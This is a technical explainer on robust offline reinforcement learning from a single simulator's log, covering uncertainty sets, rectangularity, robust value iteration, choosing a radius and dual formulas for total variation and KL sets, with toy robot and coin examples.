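# Robust offline reinforcement learning from a single simulator's data

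## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Robust offline reinforcement learning uses recorded data alone to train a decision rule for an environment that may behave differently from the one that produced the data. In the standard example, engineers run a mobile robot in a physics simulator, record its actions and their results, and train a controller on the recording. The real robot's mass and the friction of the real floor differ from the simulator's settings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists sensor noise, action delay, terrain and lighting as other possible differences, and cites earlier work in which trained controllers failed badly under mild changes of this kind.

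The usual remedy is to treat the simulator as an approximation, define a set of environments similar to it, and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set.

### One environment, one log

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a), a distribution d₀ over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

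V(s; π, P) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The Q function, Q(s,a; π, P), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s under transition probabilities P when the first action is a and the policy π chooses every later action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and equals 10 when γ = 0.9. Some papers drop the discount and stop after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. The transition probabilities may then differ from step to step.

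In a toy example with invented numbers, an upright robot can move fast, for a reward of 1 per step, or slowly, for 0.7. In the simulator it falls over on 5% of fast steps and 1% of slow ones, and a fallen robot stays down and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, always moving fast has a value V that solves V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, so V is about 6.90. Always moving slowly has a value of 0.7/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 6.42. Taking one slow step and then moving fast forever has a Q value of about 6.84, which is also below 6.90, so moving fast is optimal in the simulator.

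In offline reinforcement learning, the learner does not have these percentages. It has only a log of N transitions, each a record (s, a, r, s′), and can collect no more. The rule that chose the logged actions is the behaviour policy. The transition probabilities that produced the logged next states are the nominal model, written P°. A policy's occupancy under a given model is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted in the same way as before. If the behaviour policy never moved slowly, the log contains no data about moving slowly. This is the problem of coverage. Most theory of offline learning assumes that the policy will run in the same P° that generated the log. All work on the robust version of the problem, including that of Panaganti and colleagues, drops this assumption.

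### A set of environments

The robust version puts an uncertainty set U around the nominal model. At each state-action pair, U admits every next-state distribution within a stated distance, the radius, of the nominal one:

U(s,a) = { p : D(p, P°(· | s,a)) ≤ radius }

Panaganti and colleagues use total variation distance for D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and write the radius as ρ. In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, Shi and Chi (2022) use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is based on the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and write the radius as σ. The definitions that follow do not depend on the choice of distance and radius, though that choice matters a good deal.

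The whole set U consists of every model one can assemble by picking one distribution from each U(s,a), in any combination. This is rectangularity. The robust value of a policy is then its lowest value over the set, and the objective is to make that lowest value as high as possible:

R(π) = min over P in U of V(π, P),  and the aim is max over π of R(π)

Here V(π, P) averages the value over starting states drawn from d₀. (Strictly the minimum should be an infimum, since a set need not contain its worst member.)

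Suppose that a slippery floor could raise the toy robot's fall rate from 5% to up to 15% at high speed, but only from 1% to up to 2% at low speed. With two possible outcomes, total variation distance is the difference in fall rate, so the radii are 0.10 and 0.01. (The definition allows a different radius for each pair, though the two papers above use a single one throughout.) The worst-case value is now 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.85), or 4.26, for always moving fast and 0.7/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or 5.93, for always moving slowly. The robust choice is to go slowly, which gives up 0.47 in value if the real floor matches the simulator.

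### Two gaps, only one of which closes with data

Two different errors lie between the log and the real robot, and the literature uses "uncertainty" for both.

The sampling gap is the difference between the finite log and the simulator that produced it. With 100 fast steps on record, the estimate of the simulator's 5% fall rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. With 10,000 steps, the standard error is 0.22 points. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "sim-to-real gap" for the mismatch between the simulated environment and the one where the policy will run. More simulator data makes the estimate of the simulator's fall rate more precise but does not reduce this mismatch. If the real robot falls on 15% of fast steps, the simulator's rate is ten points too low whether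 the log holds 100 steps or a million.

This confusion arises easily because much early work on robust planning built its uncertainty sets to cover the sampling gap. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) includes every distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed transition frequencies at a state-action pair is at most F⁻¹(ω)/(2n). Here n is the number of observations of that pair, ω is the desired confidence, and F is the chi-square distribution function whose degrees of freedom equal the number of states minus one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) likewise uses an observation history to construct a set that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β.

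Such a set is sound when the log comes from the environment where the policy will run, but here the log comes from a simulator, and the set would do harm. For the toy robot at 95% confidence, the radius is 3.84/(2n), which is 0.019 at 100 observations and 0.00019 at 10,000. The divergence of the real robot's 15% fall rate from the simulator's 5% is 0.070. So if the logged frequency matches the simulator's 5%, the set stops containing the real robot after about 28 observations, and excludes it by a wider margin as more data arrive. The count of 28 is rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation.

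Shi and Chi treat the radius σ separately from the error in estimating P°. The radius is an input and stays fixed as the log grows. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N once N is large enough, and they handle it with pessimism, which lowers value estimates where data are scarce.

### Why the worst case can be taken one step at a time

Computing R(π) from its definition would mean searching over every model in U at once. Rectangularity removes the need. Picture an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the transition probabilities to hurt it. The return splits into what happens at the present step and everything after. The opponent's choice for the present step is some p in U(s,a), and in a rectangular set that choice rules out nothing later. The opponent can therefore settle the worst continuation from each possible next state first, and then choose the p that puts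 most weight on the bad ones. For the best policy this gives the robust Bellman equation, Q = TQ, where T is the robust Bellman operator:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) · max over b of Q(s′,b)

The sum runs over next states s′. Apart from the minimum over p, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

The argument fails if the choices are tied together. Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and only later reveals its colour. Suppose a bet pays 1 on red, and blue balls make up between 1/6 and 1/2 of the urn. The chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the blue share. A rectangular set, however, lets the opponent use a blue share of 1/6 for the chance that the ball is not green (1/2), and a share of 1/2 for the chance that it is red given that it is not green (2/5).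 The product is 1/5, a worst case that no actual urn can produce. Friction also ties the choices together, since a floor that is slippery in one of the robot's states is usually slippery in all of them. A rectangular set that contains the real floor still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound may be lower than necessary.

The opponent in this derivation may also pick a different p on every visit to the same pair, whereas a real robot's mass does not change from one second to the next. Iyengar proves that this extra freedom does not help the opponent against a policy that always does the same thing in the same state. The value is the same whether the transition probabilities are fixed or changing. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, state the corresponding result for discounted problems without a time limit, with policies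 that may depend on time as well as state. But a policy with memory could learn the fixed environment as it goes and adapt, and Iyengar notes that the best response to a fixed but unknown model is in general such a policy.

### Robust value iteration

The operator T is a contraction. Take two Q functions that differ by at most c at any entry. Under any single p, the expected values of the next state differ by at most c, so the minima over p also differ by at most c, and after discounting the updates differ by at most γc:

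‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

where the bars mean the largest absolute entry. It follows that exactly one Q satisfies Q = TQ, and that applying T over and over leads to it from any starting point. This procedure is robust value iteration. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a start at zero, the error after m rounds is at most γᵐ/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.9 it takes 66 rounds to guarantee an error below 0.01. For the upright toy robot the successive estimates are 1, 1.77, 2.35, 2.80 and 3.17, on their way to 5.93. The first four rounds favour moving fast. The fifth switches to slow, because only then is the future long enough for staying upright to pay.

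Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, are credited with solving this planning problem, in which the set is known and the policy must be found. Satia and Lave had studied a version in 1973, but with sets that required much more computation. The 2005 papers showed that for well-chosen sets, finding the worst case takes little extra computation. In Iyengar's trials on random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, the ordinary and robust methods both needed a little over 150 iterations, and the robust one took somewhat less than twice as long.

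Unlike a planner, an offline learner is not given P°, so U is also unknown. It has no samples from any model in U other than P°, so it must estimate the minimum in T from simulator data alone. Rewriting the minimum in its dual form makes this possible.

How hard the learning is depends on how the learner can get data:

- With a fixed log, the learner has whatever state-action pairs the behaviour policy happened to visit, in whatever proportions.
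- With a simulator open to queries (a generative model, in the literature), the learner can ask for a next state at any pair it likes, and so can sample all of them equally.
- With live interaction, the learner chooses its own actions but has to reach each state by acting, and it bears the consequences on the way.

A result proved for one kind of data access does not automatically hold for another. Panaganti and colleagues point out that several earlier guarantees in robust learning assumed a simulator that the learner could query, and therefore an equal number of samples for every state-action pair.

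### What a guarantee promises

A typical theorem in this field says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the log, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

R(π̂) ≥ max over π of R(π) − ε

once the log is large enough and covers the right pairs. This is a statement about robust value. To get from there to the real robot takes one more premise, that the real transition probabilities P_real belong to U. Given that premise,

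V(π̂, P_real) ≥ R(π̂) ≥ max over π of R(π) − ε

because the real environment is then one of those over which R takes the minimum. The toy robot moving slowly will earn at least 5.93 on any floor in the set. On a floor polished enough to tip it over on 10% of slow steps, it earns 3.68. No theorem has failed in that case, since the floor was never in the set.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that π̂ is close to the best policy for the real environment. π̂ may perform much worse than that policy, as the toy robot does when the floor matches the simulator. Iyengar measured this loss in three simulated stopping problems, where the only decision is when to quit. At 95% confidence, the robust policy gave up about 15% of the reward available under the estimated model, and its worst-case reward was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. He called the experiments preliminary,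 and his sets guarded only against the sampling gap.

The assumption that P_real lies in U cannot be checked against the log, because every transition in the log came from P°. The log could be identical whether or not the simulator closely resembles the real robot. The engineers have to justify the assumption from what they know about the floor and the machine.

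## Choosing which environments to guard against

The engineers have to decide which environments U contains before learning starts. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a choice of the set's shape and size. The shape depends on how the engineers measure the distance between two next-state distributions, and on whether the worst case at one state-action pair restricts the worst case at another. The size is the radius. No learning algorithm can make up for a set that leaves out the real environment, or for one so large that every policy performs very badly in its worst case.

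### Ways of measuring a change

Write q for the simulator's next-state distribution at some state-action pair and p for a candidate real one. Five kinds of set recur in the literature:

- A radius of ρ in total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|, lets the opponent take up to ρ of the probability from any next states and put it on any others. This suits occasional events that the simulator's designers left out, such as a jammed wheel.
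- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′)). It suits events that the simulator does produce, but at the wrong rate.
- Chi-square divergence is Σ (p(s′) − q(s′))²/q(s′). It suits the same kind of change, but makes a large increase in a rare outcome more costly.
- Wasserstein distance needs a distance between states, such as centimetres. It is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn q into p. It suits small, consistent offsets.
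- An R-contamination set contains every mixture (1 − R)q + Rq′, where q′ is any distribution at all. It suits a fault that strikes with probability R at each step and can leave the system anywhere.

Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart outcomes are, unlike total variation distance and KL divergence. Suppose a simulator divides the floor into 1 cm cells and a braking robot always stops in the same cell, while the real robot always stops 2 cm further on. The two distributions share no outcome, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and their KL divergence is infinite. Their Wasserstein distance is 2 cm.

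Rewards can also differ from the simulator's. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) defines a separate uncertainty set for rewards, with its own radius, while Blanchet and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function.

### What a radius means on a coin

Suppose that the simulator's coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the learner earns 1 on heads. The lowest heads probability h within a KL radius σ solves

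h log(h/0.6) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/0.4) = σ

with natural logarithms. A radius of 0.01 reaches down to about 0.53, a radius of 0.1 to 0.38, and a radius of 0.2 to 0.29. For small shifts the left side is close to (h − 0.6)²/(2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the shift grows roughly with the square root of the radius. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 only about triples it. A KL radius of 0.01 looks negligible, yet it already takes seven percentage points off the chance of winning.

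The total variation radius that reaches 0.38 is about 0.22. For each set, the table uses the smallest radius that reaches 0.38 on the coin, then applies it to a rare outcome and to one the simulator never produces.

| Set | Radius that reaches 0.38 | Highest probability of an outcome with probability 1% in the simulator | Highest probability of an outcome that never occurs in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
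| Total variation | 0.22 | 23% | 22% |
| KL | 0.10 | 8% | 0 |
| Chi-square | 0.21 | 6% | 0 |
| R-contamination | 0.37 | 38% | 37% |

These differences can change which policy is robust. Suppose the toy robot's engineers still want to guard against a 15% fall rate at high speed, but use the same radius at every pair. A total variation radius of 0.10 achieves this, but also lets the slow fall rate rise from 1% to 11%. At γ = 0.9, the worst-case values are 4.26 for always moving fast and 3.52 for always moving slowly, so the robust policy is to move fast. A KL radius of 0.070 allows the same 15% fall rate at high speed, but lets the slow fall rate rise only to 6.6%. The worst-case value of always moving slowly is then 4.39, which is higher than the 4.26 for moving fast, so the robust policy is to move slowly.

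Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use the R-contamination set to learn from a simulator's samples. This set lies inside the total variation ball of radius R, so the ball is more conservative, since a larger set can only lower the worst case. Wang and Zou note the containment but conclude that the ball is less conservative. On the coin, contamination with R = 0.22 lowers the chance of heads to 0.47, because the opponent has to scale down heads and tails in the same proportion. The total variation ball of the same radius lowers it to 0.38.

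### Next states the simulator never produces

The zeros in the last column of the table stay at zero however large the radius. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) writes total variation, KL and chi-square in a common form, Σ q f(p/q), with f(x) equal to |x − 1|/2, x log x and (x − 1)², respectively. If p puts probability m on an outcome and q for that outcome shrinks towards zero, the outcome's contribution to total variation tends to m/2, while its contributions to KL and chi-square grow without limit.

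A KL set around a simulator in which wheels never jam contains no environment in which wheels jam. If the simulator is deterministic, the KL set contains only the simulator, and the robust policy is the ordinary optimal one. A total variation set of radius 0.1 includes environments where the wheel jams on up to 10% of steps. A Wasserstein set also allows new outcomes, but the farther an outcome is from the simulator's, the less probability it can receive. A radius of 2 cm allows all of the probability to move by 2 cm, or 1% of it by 2 metres.

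The formulas above put the real distribution first and the nominal one second, as Blanchet and colleagues do, for example. With the order reversed, a KL set would allow next states that the simulator never produces and would exclude any environment in which one of the simulator's next states is impossible.

### Separate or connected worst cases

If the uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair, each update needs one minimisation per action. Julien Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that at least one optimal policy is deterministic when such a set is compact (closed and bounded), even if it is not convex.

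Rectangularity by state lets the opponent choose separately at each state but ties together the actions available there. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where the opponent can choose any p from 0 to 1. A policy that picks between them by a fair coin toss reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. If the opponent could choose separately for each state-action pair, it would set both probabilities to zero, and no policy could guarantee any chance of reaching the good state. Tying the actions together makes each update a game between the policy and the opponent, and the best policy may have to randomise.

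Problems with too many states to list often use rectangularity by linear feature. Suppose that every next-state distribution is a mixture of d basic distributions, or factors:

P(s′ | s,a) = φ₁(s,a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a) μ_d(s′)

The weights φ are known, non-negative and add up to 1. The opponent changes each factor μ separately, and each change affects every pair that uses that factor. If μ₂ describes motion on a wet floor, a worse μ₂ affects each pair in proportion to its weight on μ₂. An update needs only d minimisations, however many states there are. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the literature calls this r-rectangularity in general and d-rectangularity in linear models.

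The saving depends on the reward. If the reward depends on the next state, Grand-Clément shows that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard with a single factor, so no fast general method is known. If the reward depends only on the state and action, letting the opponent pick a new version of each factor at every pair doesn't change the worst case, because the version of μ₂ that puts the most weight on low-value states is the worst one for every pair.

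Independent choices give the opponent an advantage when changing one physical parameter makes one task easier and another harder. Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then drag a crate. With the lowest plausible friction, it succeeds at the ramp with probability 0.6 and at the crate with probability 0.9. With the highest, these probabilities are swapped, and in between they change linearly. Whatever the friction, the robot completes both tasks with probability at least 0.54. A set that is rectangular by pair or by state lets the opponent combine low friction on the ramp with high friction under the crate, which reduces the probability to 0.36, lower than any single friction value can produce. If low friction were worse for both tasks, the opponent would choose it for both, and the bound would be exact.

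Requiring the same friction everywhere links the uncertainty across states, which can make the robust problem hard to solve. For general convex sets, evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves that for a compact set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set's convex hull is rectangular by state. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites the hardness as the reason sets that are rectangular by state-action pair are common, even though uncertainties at a state are often correlated. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) offers a partial remedy, using sets that tie transitions together through shared factors at some states and leave the other states independent.

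### The objection that worst cases are too pessimistic

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary, although a floor, for example, isn't chosen to exploit a robot's weaknesses. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) similarly argues that in bandits, which are decision problems without later states, sets of environments defined by a distance are so large that they lead to overly conservative policies. Such a set, if big enough to include one plausible change, also includes every other change of the same size, most of which have no physical cause.

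The pessimism compounds over many steps. Suppose that one state earns nothing and has no exit. With a total variation radius of ρ at every state-action pair, the opponent can send the robot there with probability at least ρ on each step, so with rewards of at most 1 no policy has a robust value above 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)). For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1 this limit is 9.2, compared with a highest possible value of 100 without an opponent. The robust policy becomes short-sighted because a reward 20 steps ahead counts for at most 0.10 of its size, compared with 0.82 under discounting alone.

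Caution of this kind doesn't guarantee good results in bad conditions. The single total variation radius of 0.10 allowed an 11% fall rate on slow steps, which no floor the engineers considered would cause, and so it made the toy robot move fast. On the slippery floor they feared, moving fast earns 4.26 and moving slowly earns 5.93, a loss of about 1.7. This seems to me the most serious version of the objection, because it applies even to someone who cares only about the worst realistic case.

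*Robust Successor Features* optimizes average performance over the set of environments instead of worst-case performance. This requires a probability for each environment, and it no longer gives a lower bound on real performance, because a policy with a good average can still fail badly in some environments. Most other approaches still optimize for the worst case but use a smaller set.

The simplest change is to give each state-action pair its own radius, as in the toy robot's original set, where the robust choice was to move slowly.

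Blanchet and colleagues introduce factored sets for robust offline learning. These sets split the state into components that each depend on only a few others, and give each component its own radius. Suppose that each of two wheels slips on 5% of steps, independently of the other. With a total variation radius of 0.05 for each wheel, either can slip on up to 10% of steps, so both slip together on at most 1%. The smallest total variation ball around the joint distribution that contains all of these cases has a radius of 0.0975, and it allows both wheels to slip together on up to 10% of steps. The factored set is much smaller, but it is valid only if the wheels slip independently, so it doesn't cover a patch of oil under both.

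Another kind of set limits how often the opponent may act. Grand-Clément describes a model in which the transitions may depart from the nominal ones at most k times in a run, and planning stays tractable if the state includes a count of the departures so far. For the toy robot that always moves fast, allowing a single step with a 15% fall rate gives a worst-case value of 6.28, compared with 4.26 when every step may be that bad. But the policy needs this count as an input, and a robot that stays upright can't tell whether its chance of falling on that step was 5% or 15%.

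### Penalties in place of hard limits

A regularised, or penalised, formulation drops the radius and makes the opponent pay for distance. The worst-case expectation becomes

min over all p of  Σ p(s′) V(s′) + λ D(p, q)

The larger the weight λ, the closer the opponent stays to the simulator. *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (2023) presents both versions, with ρ as the robustness parameter for the hard limit and λ for the penalty. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* found in its experiments that the two gave equivalent policies when λ was well chosen. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) reports similar performance from the two in a small simulated problem with three steps, where both beat the non-robust policy once the perturbation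 exceeded 0.6.

The two versions respond differently to the scale of the rewards. For the coin, a KL penalty with λ = 1.11 and a hard limit with radius 0.1 both give a worst-case heads probability of 0.38. If heads pays 10 instead of 1, the hard limit still gives 0.38, but the penalty version gives about 0.0002, because the opponent gains more from lowering the probability while the penalty for doing so stays the same. A λ chosen for one scale of reward is therefore wrong for another. Even within a single problem, a fixed λ acts like a larger radius wherever the possible next states differ more in value.

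The penalty removes the set's sharp boundary. For any p, the expected value of the next state is at least the penalised worst case minus λ D(p, q), so the bound weakens gradually as the real environment moves away from the simulator. The engineers still have to choose λ, which is harder to relate to a floor or a motor than a change in fall rate is.

### Choosing a radius without real data

Shi and Chi take σ as given, and Wang and Zou assume that R is known. Choosing the radius by holding back part of the log and keeping the value whose policy does best on it would, apart from sampling noise, lead to a radius of zero. This is because the held-back transitions also come from P°, and the ordinary optimal policy is by definition the best one in P°.

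Methods that calibrate a radius statistically need outcomes from the environment where the decisions take effect. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a paper on forecasting rather than reinforcement learning, sets the radius near a high quantile of the gaps between forecasts and outcomes. On a simulator's log, the same procedure would measure the simulator's randomness and the error in modelling the simulator.

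The remaining basis for choosing a radius is knowledge of the machine and its surroundings. If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.6 and the floor's specification allows values down to 0.5, the radius can be calculated from the stopping distance, v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. Lowering the coefficient to 0.5 adds 1.7 cm to the stopping distance at 1 metre per second and 6.8 cm at 2 metres per second. These added distances are the Wasserstein radii for the two braking actions. The second is four times the first, so a single radius would not suit both.

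When the known range is over probabilities, the radius is the largest distance from the nominal distribution to any distribution in the range. If the real coin's chance of heads is between 0.5 and 0.7, the total variation radius is 0.1 and the KL radius is 0.022. Faults that the simulator lacks need a separate allowance. If jams occur in at most one in 1,000 steps, according to a datasheet, R-contamination of 0.001 covers them. At γ = 0.99, this allowance lowers the highest possible value only from 100 to 91, even if every jam ends the run.

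With several simulators, or one simulator run at several settings, no radius is needed. Xu and colleagues build their set from the models of several data sources, such as hospitals, and let the opponent choose a mixture of sources separately for each linear feature. The set contains every source, but it also contains combinations that match no source, so it has a milder form of the problem with the ramp and the crate. This method needs more than a log from one simulator at one setting.

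Experiments that varied the training radius show how much a mismatch between the radius and the test shift matters. In a multi-agent game in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), the average return under a large test shift was 0.037 with no robustness, 0.214 with a training radius of 0.1 and 0.254 with 0.2, and the gains flattened out at larger radii. The result is based on three random seeds. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained controllers for a simulated hopping robot from a fixed log, with radii from 1 to 50 on its own scale. A small radius was enough when the test noise was 0.05. When the noise was 0.2, a small radius performed poorly, and radii of 20 or 50 restored performance. In both papers, the experimenters set the test shift themselves, so they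 could see which radius matched it.

Engineers who don't know the shift can sweep over radii to find where the policy changes. If they hold the toy robot's worst slow fall rate at 2% and raise the limit on the fast one, moving fast remains the robust choice until the fast fall rate reaches 7.6%, a total variation radius of about 0.026. Above that, the robot should move slowly. The decision is the same whether the real floor would cause falls on 12% or 15% of fast steps, so the engineers only have to judge whether the rate could exceed 7.6%.

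## Estimating worst-case values from one simulator's data

Robust value iteration needs a worst-case expected value at every state-action pair, but the log only contains next states from the nominal model. Wang and Zou call this the "off-transition-kernel" setting (a transition kernel is a full set of transition probabilities), by analogy with off-policy learning, where the data come from a policy other than the one being studied.

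### Why the learner cannot try every model

The direct approach would be to collect data from each model in U, evaluate the policy in each, and keep the lowest result. Panaganti and colleagues call this clearly infeasible, because U contains infinitely many models.

Replacing the continuum with a coarse grid does not help much. Shi and Chi test their method on a betting game in which a gambler's balance runs from 0 to 50. On each turn the gambler stakes a whole number, no more than the balance and no more than the amount still needed to reach 50, on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The game ends at 0, at 50 or after 100 bets, and only reaching 50 earns a reward. This small game has 676 state-action pairs. With just two candidate next-state distributions at each pair there are 2⁶⁷⁶ models, or about 3 × 10²⁰³. (At 51 of the pairs the stake is zero, so the coin makes no difference.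 Leaving them out still gives about 10¹⁸⁸.)

Under rectangularity, the learner does not have to list whole models, but it would still need next states drawn from every candidate distribution at each state-action pair. It also cannot specify these distributions, because P° is unknown.

Nor can the engineers pick one bad model in advance and collect data from that, because the worst model depends on the policy. If a robot drives close to a wall on its left, the worst steering fault pulls it left. If its policy is to keep close to the right-hand wall, the worst fault pulls it right. (Training on several simulators is a different remedy, and needs more than one log.)

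### Why reweighting whole episodes fails

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate an expectation under one distribution from samples of another. It weights each sample by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the learner has flips of the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and wants to estimate how a betting policy would do if that probability were 0.378. Each head gets a weight of 0.378/0.6, or 0.63, and each tail 0.622/0.4, or 1.555. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its flips.

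The average weight is 1, as it should be. The average squared weight for one flip is

0.378²/0.6 + 0.622²/0.4 ≈ 1.205

and for an episode of 100 independent flips it is this number to the power of 100, or about 1.3 × 10⁸. The variance is therefore also about 1.3 × 10⁸. Merely confirming that the average weight is 1, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about 13 billion episodes.

An episode with 60 heads, typical of the 0.6 coin, has a weight of about 0.00004, so it contributes almost nothing. An episode with 38 heads, typical of the 0.378 coin, has a weight of about 18,000. But the 0.6 coin gives 38 heads or fewer in less than one episode in 100,000. A log of 10,000 episodes would probably contain none, so the estimate would be far too low, and nobody could tell from the data.

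Panaganti and colleagues reject importance sampling because of this high variance. It also requires the learner to know which model to imitate, and reweighting cannot produce a next state that never occurs in the log.

### The dual form for total variation distance

The dual form avoids searching over models. For a fixed state-action pair, let q be the nominal next-state distribution, V(s′) the value of next state s′, and V_min the lowest value of any state. The task is to minimize E_p[V], the expected value when the next state follows p, over all distributions p within total variation distance ρ of q.

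Choose any number η that is at least V_min, and cap every value at η. The capped value is η − (η − V)₊, where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Capping can only lower an expectation, so

E_p[V] ≥ E_p[η − (η − V)₊]

The capped values all lie between V_min and η. Going from q to p moves at most ρ of the probability, and moving it lowers the expectation by at most η − V_min per unit of probability. It follows that

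E_p[V] ≥ η − E_q[(η − V)₊] − ρ(η − V_min)

for every p in the set. The right-hand side contains no p, so any η gives a lower bound on the worst case that the learner can compute from q alone.

The best η makes the bound exact. The opponent's strongest move is to take ρ of the probability from the highest-valued next states, working downwards, and put it on the lowest-valued state. If η is the value at which the opponent stops, the expectation after the move equals the right-hand side. The worst case is therefore

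min over p of E_p[V] = max over η of { η − E_q[(η − V)₊] − ρ(η − V_min) }

Panaganti and colleagues reach the same formula from a general duality result for the family of distances that includes total variation, KL and chi-square.

Suppose the next state has value 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 7.5. With a radius of 0.2, the opponent moves 0.2 of the probability from 10 to 0, which changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The worst-case mean is 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.5.

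In the dual form, η = 10 gives an expected shortfall E_q[(10 − V)₊] of 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 and a last term of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the result is 10 − 2.5 − 2 = 5.5, as before. Setting η = 5 gives 3.5 and η = 12 gives 5.1, which are valid but looser lower bounds. The objective is piecewise linear in η, with breakpoints at the next-state values, so in a small problem the learner only has to try those values and V_min.

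Every term except V_min is an expectation under q. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the problem, including states that never follow this pair in the simulator, because a total variation set allows new outcomes. In a small problem, the learner can look it up in its current table of values. For large problems, Panaganti and colleagues assume there is a "fail-state" that gives no reward and can't be left under any model, such as a robot having collapsed and being unable to get up, which makes V_min 0. They also replace the separate search for η at each pair with a single learned function.

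### The dual form for KL divergence

For a KL set of radius σ, start with any positive number λ and shift the nominal distribution towards low-valued next states:

p_λ(s′) = q(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) / Z,  where Z = E_q[exp(−V/λ)]

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take any other distribution p that assigns no probability to outcomes impossible under q. Writing out the definition of its KL divergence from p_λ gives

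KL(p, p_λ) = KL(p, q) + E_p[V]/λ + log Z

The left side is never negative, and KL(p, q) is at most σ for every p in the set. Rearranging gives

E_p[V] ≥ −λ log Z − λσ

This holds with equality when p is p_λ itself and its divergence from q is exactly σ. So the worst case is

min over p of E_p[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_q[exp(−V/λ)] − λσ }

and again the only expectation is under the nominal distribution.

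For the 0.6 coin, let heads lead to a state worth 10 and tails to a state worth 0, with σ = 0.1. At λ ≈ 11.1, exp(−10/λ) is about 0.405, so Z is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.643. Subtracting the second term, 1.11, from the first, 4.89, gives a worst case of 3.78. This matches the lowest heads probability found earlier for this radius, about 0.38, multiplied by 10. As before, other values of λ give looser bounds, such as 3.16 at λ = 5 and 3.39 at λ = 20.

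Shi and Chi note that if the highest value is M, the best λ lies between 0 and M/σ, so a one-dimensional search is enough to find it. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust Markov decision processes, describes a bisection method for the robust update that works for KL, total variation and chi-square sets.

The shifted distribution at λ ≈ 11.1 multiplies the probability of heads by 0.63 and that of tails by 1.555, which are the importance weights from the betting example. The KL dual therefore reweights the log one transition at a time, with weights that follow from the next-state values. The average squared weight stays at 1.2 because the learner never multiplies weights along an episode.

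The best λ is 0 when the radius σ is at least log(1/q₀), where q₀ is the nominal probability of the worst next state that q allows. The opponent can then put all the probability on that state. For the coin, the threshold is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, and beyond it the worst case is 0. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that the whole task becomes a "worst-path" problem when σ exceeds log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability anywhere in the nominal model. In a worst-path problem, it matters which next states are possible but not how probable they are.

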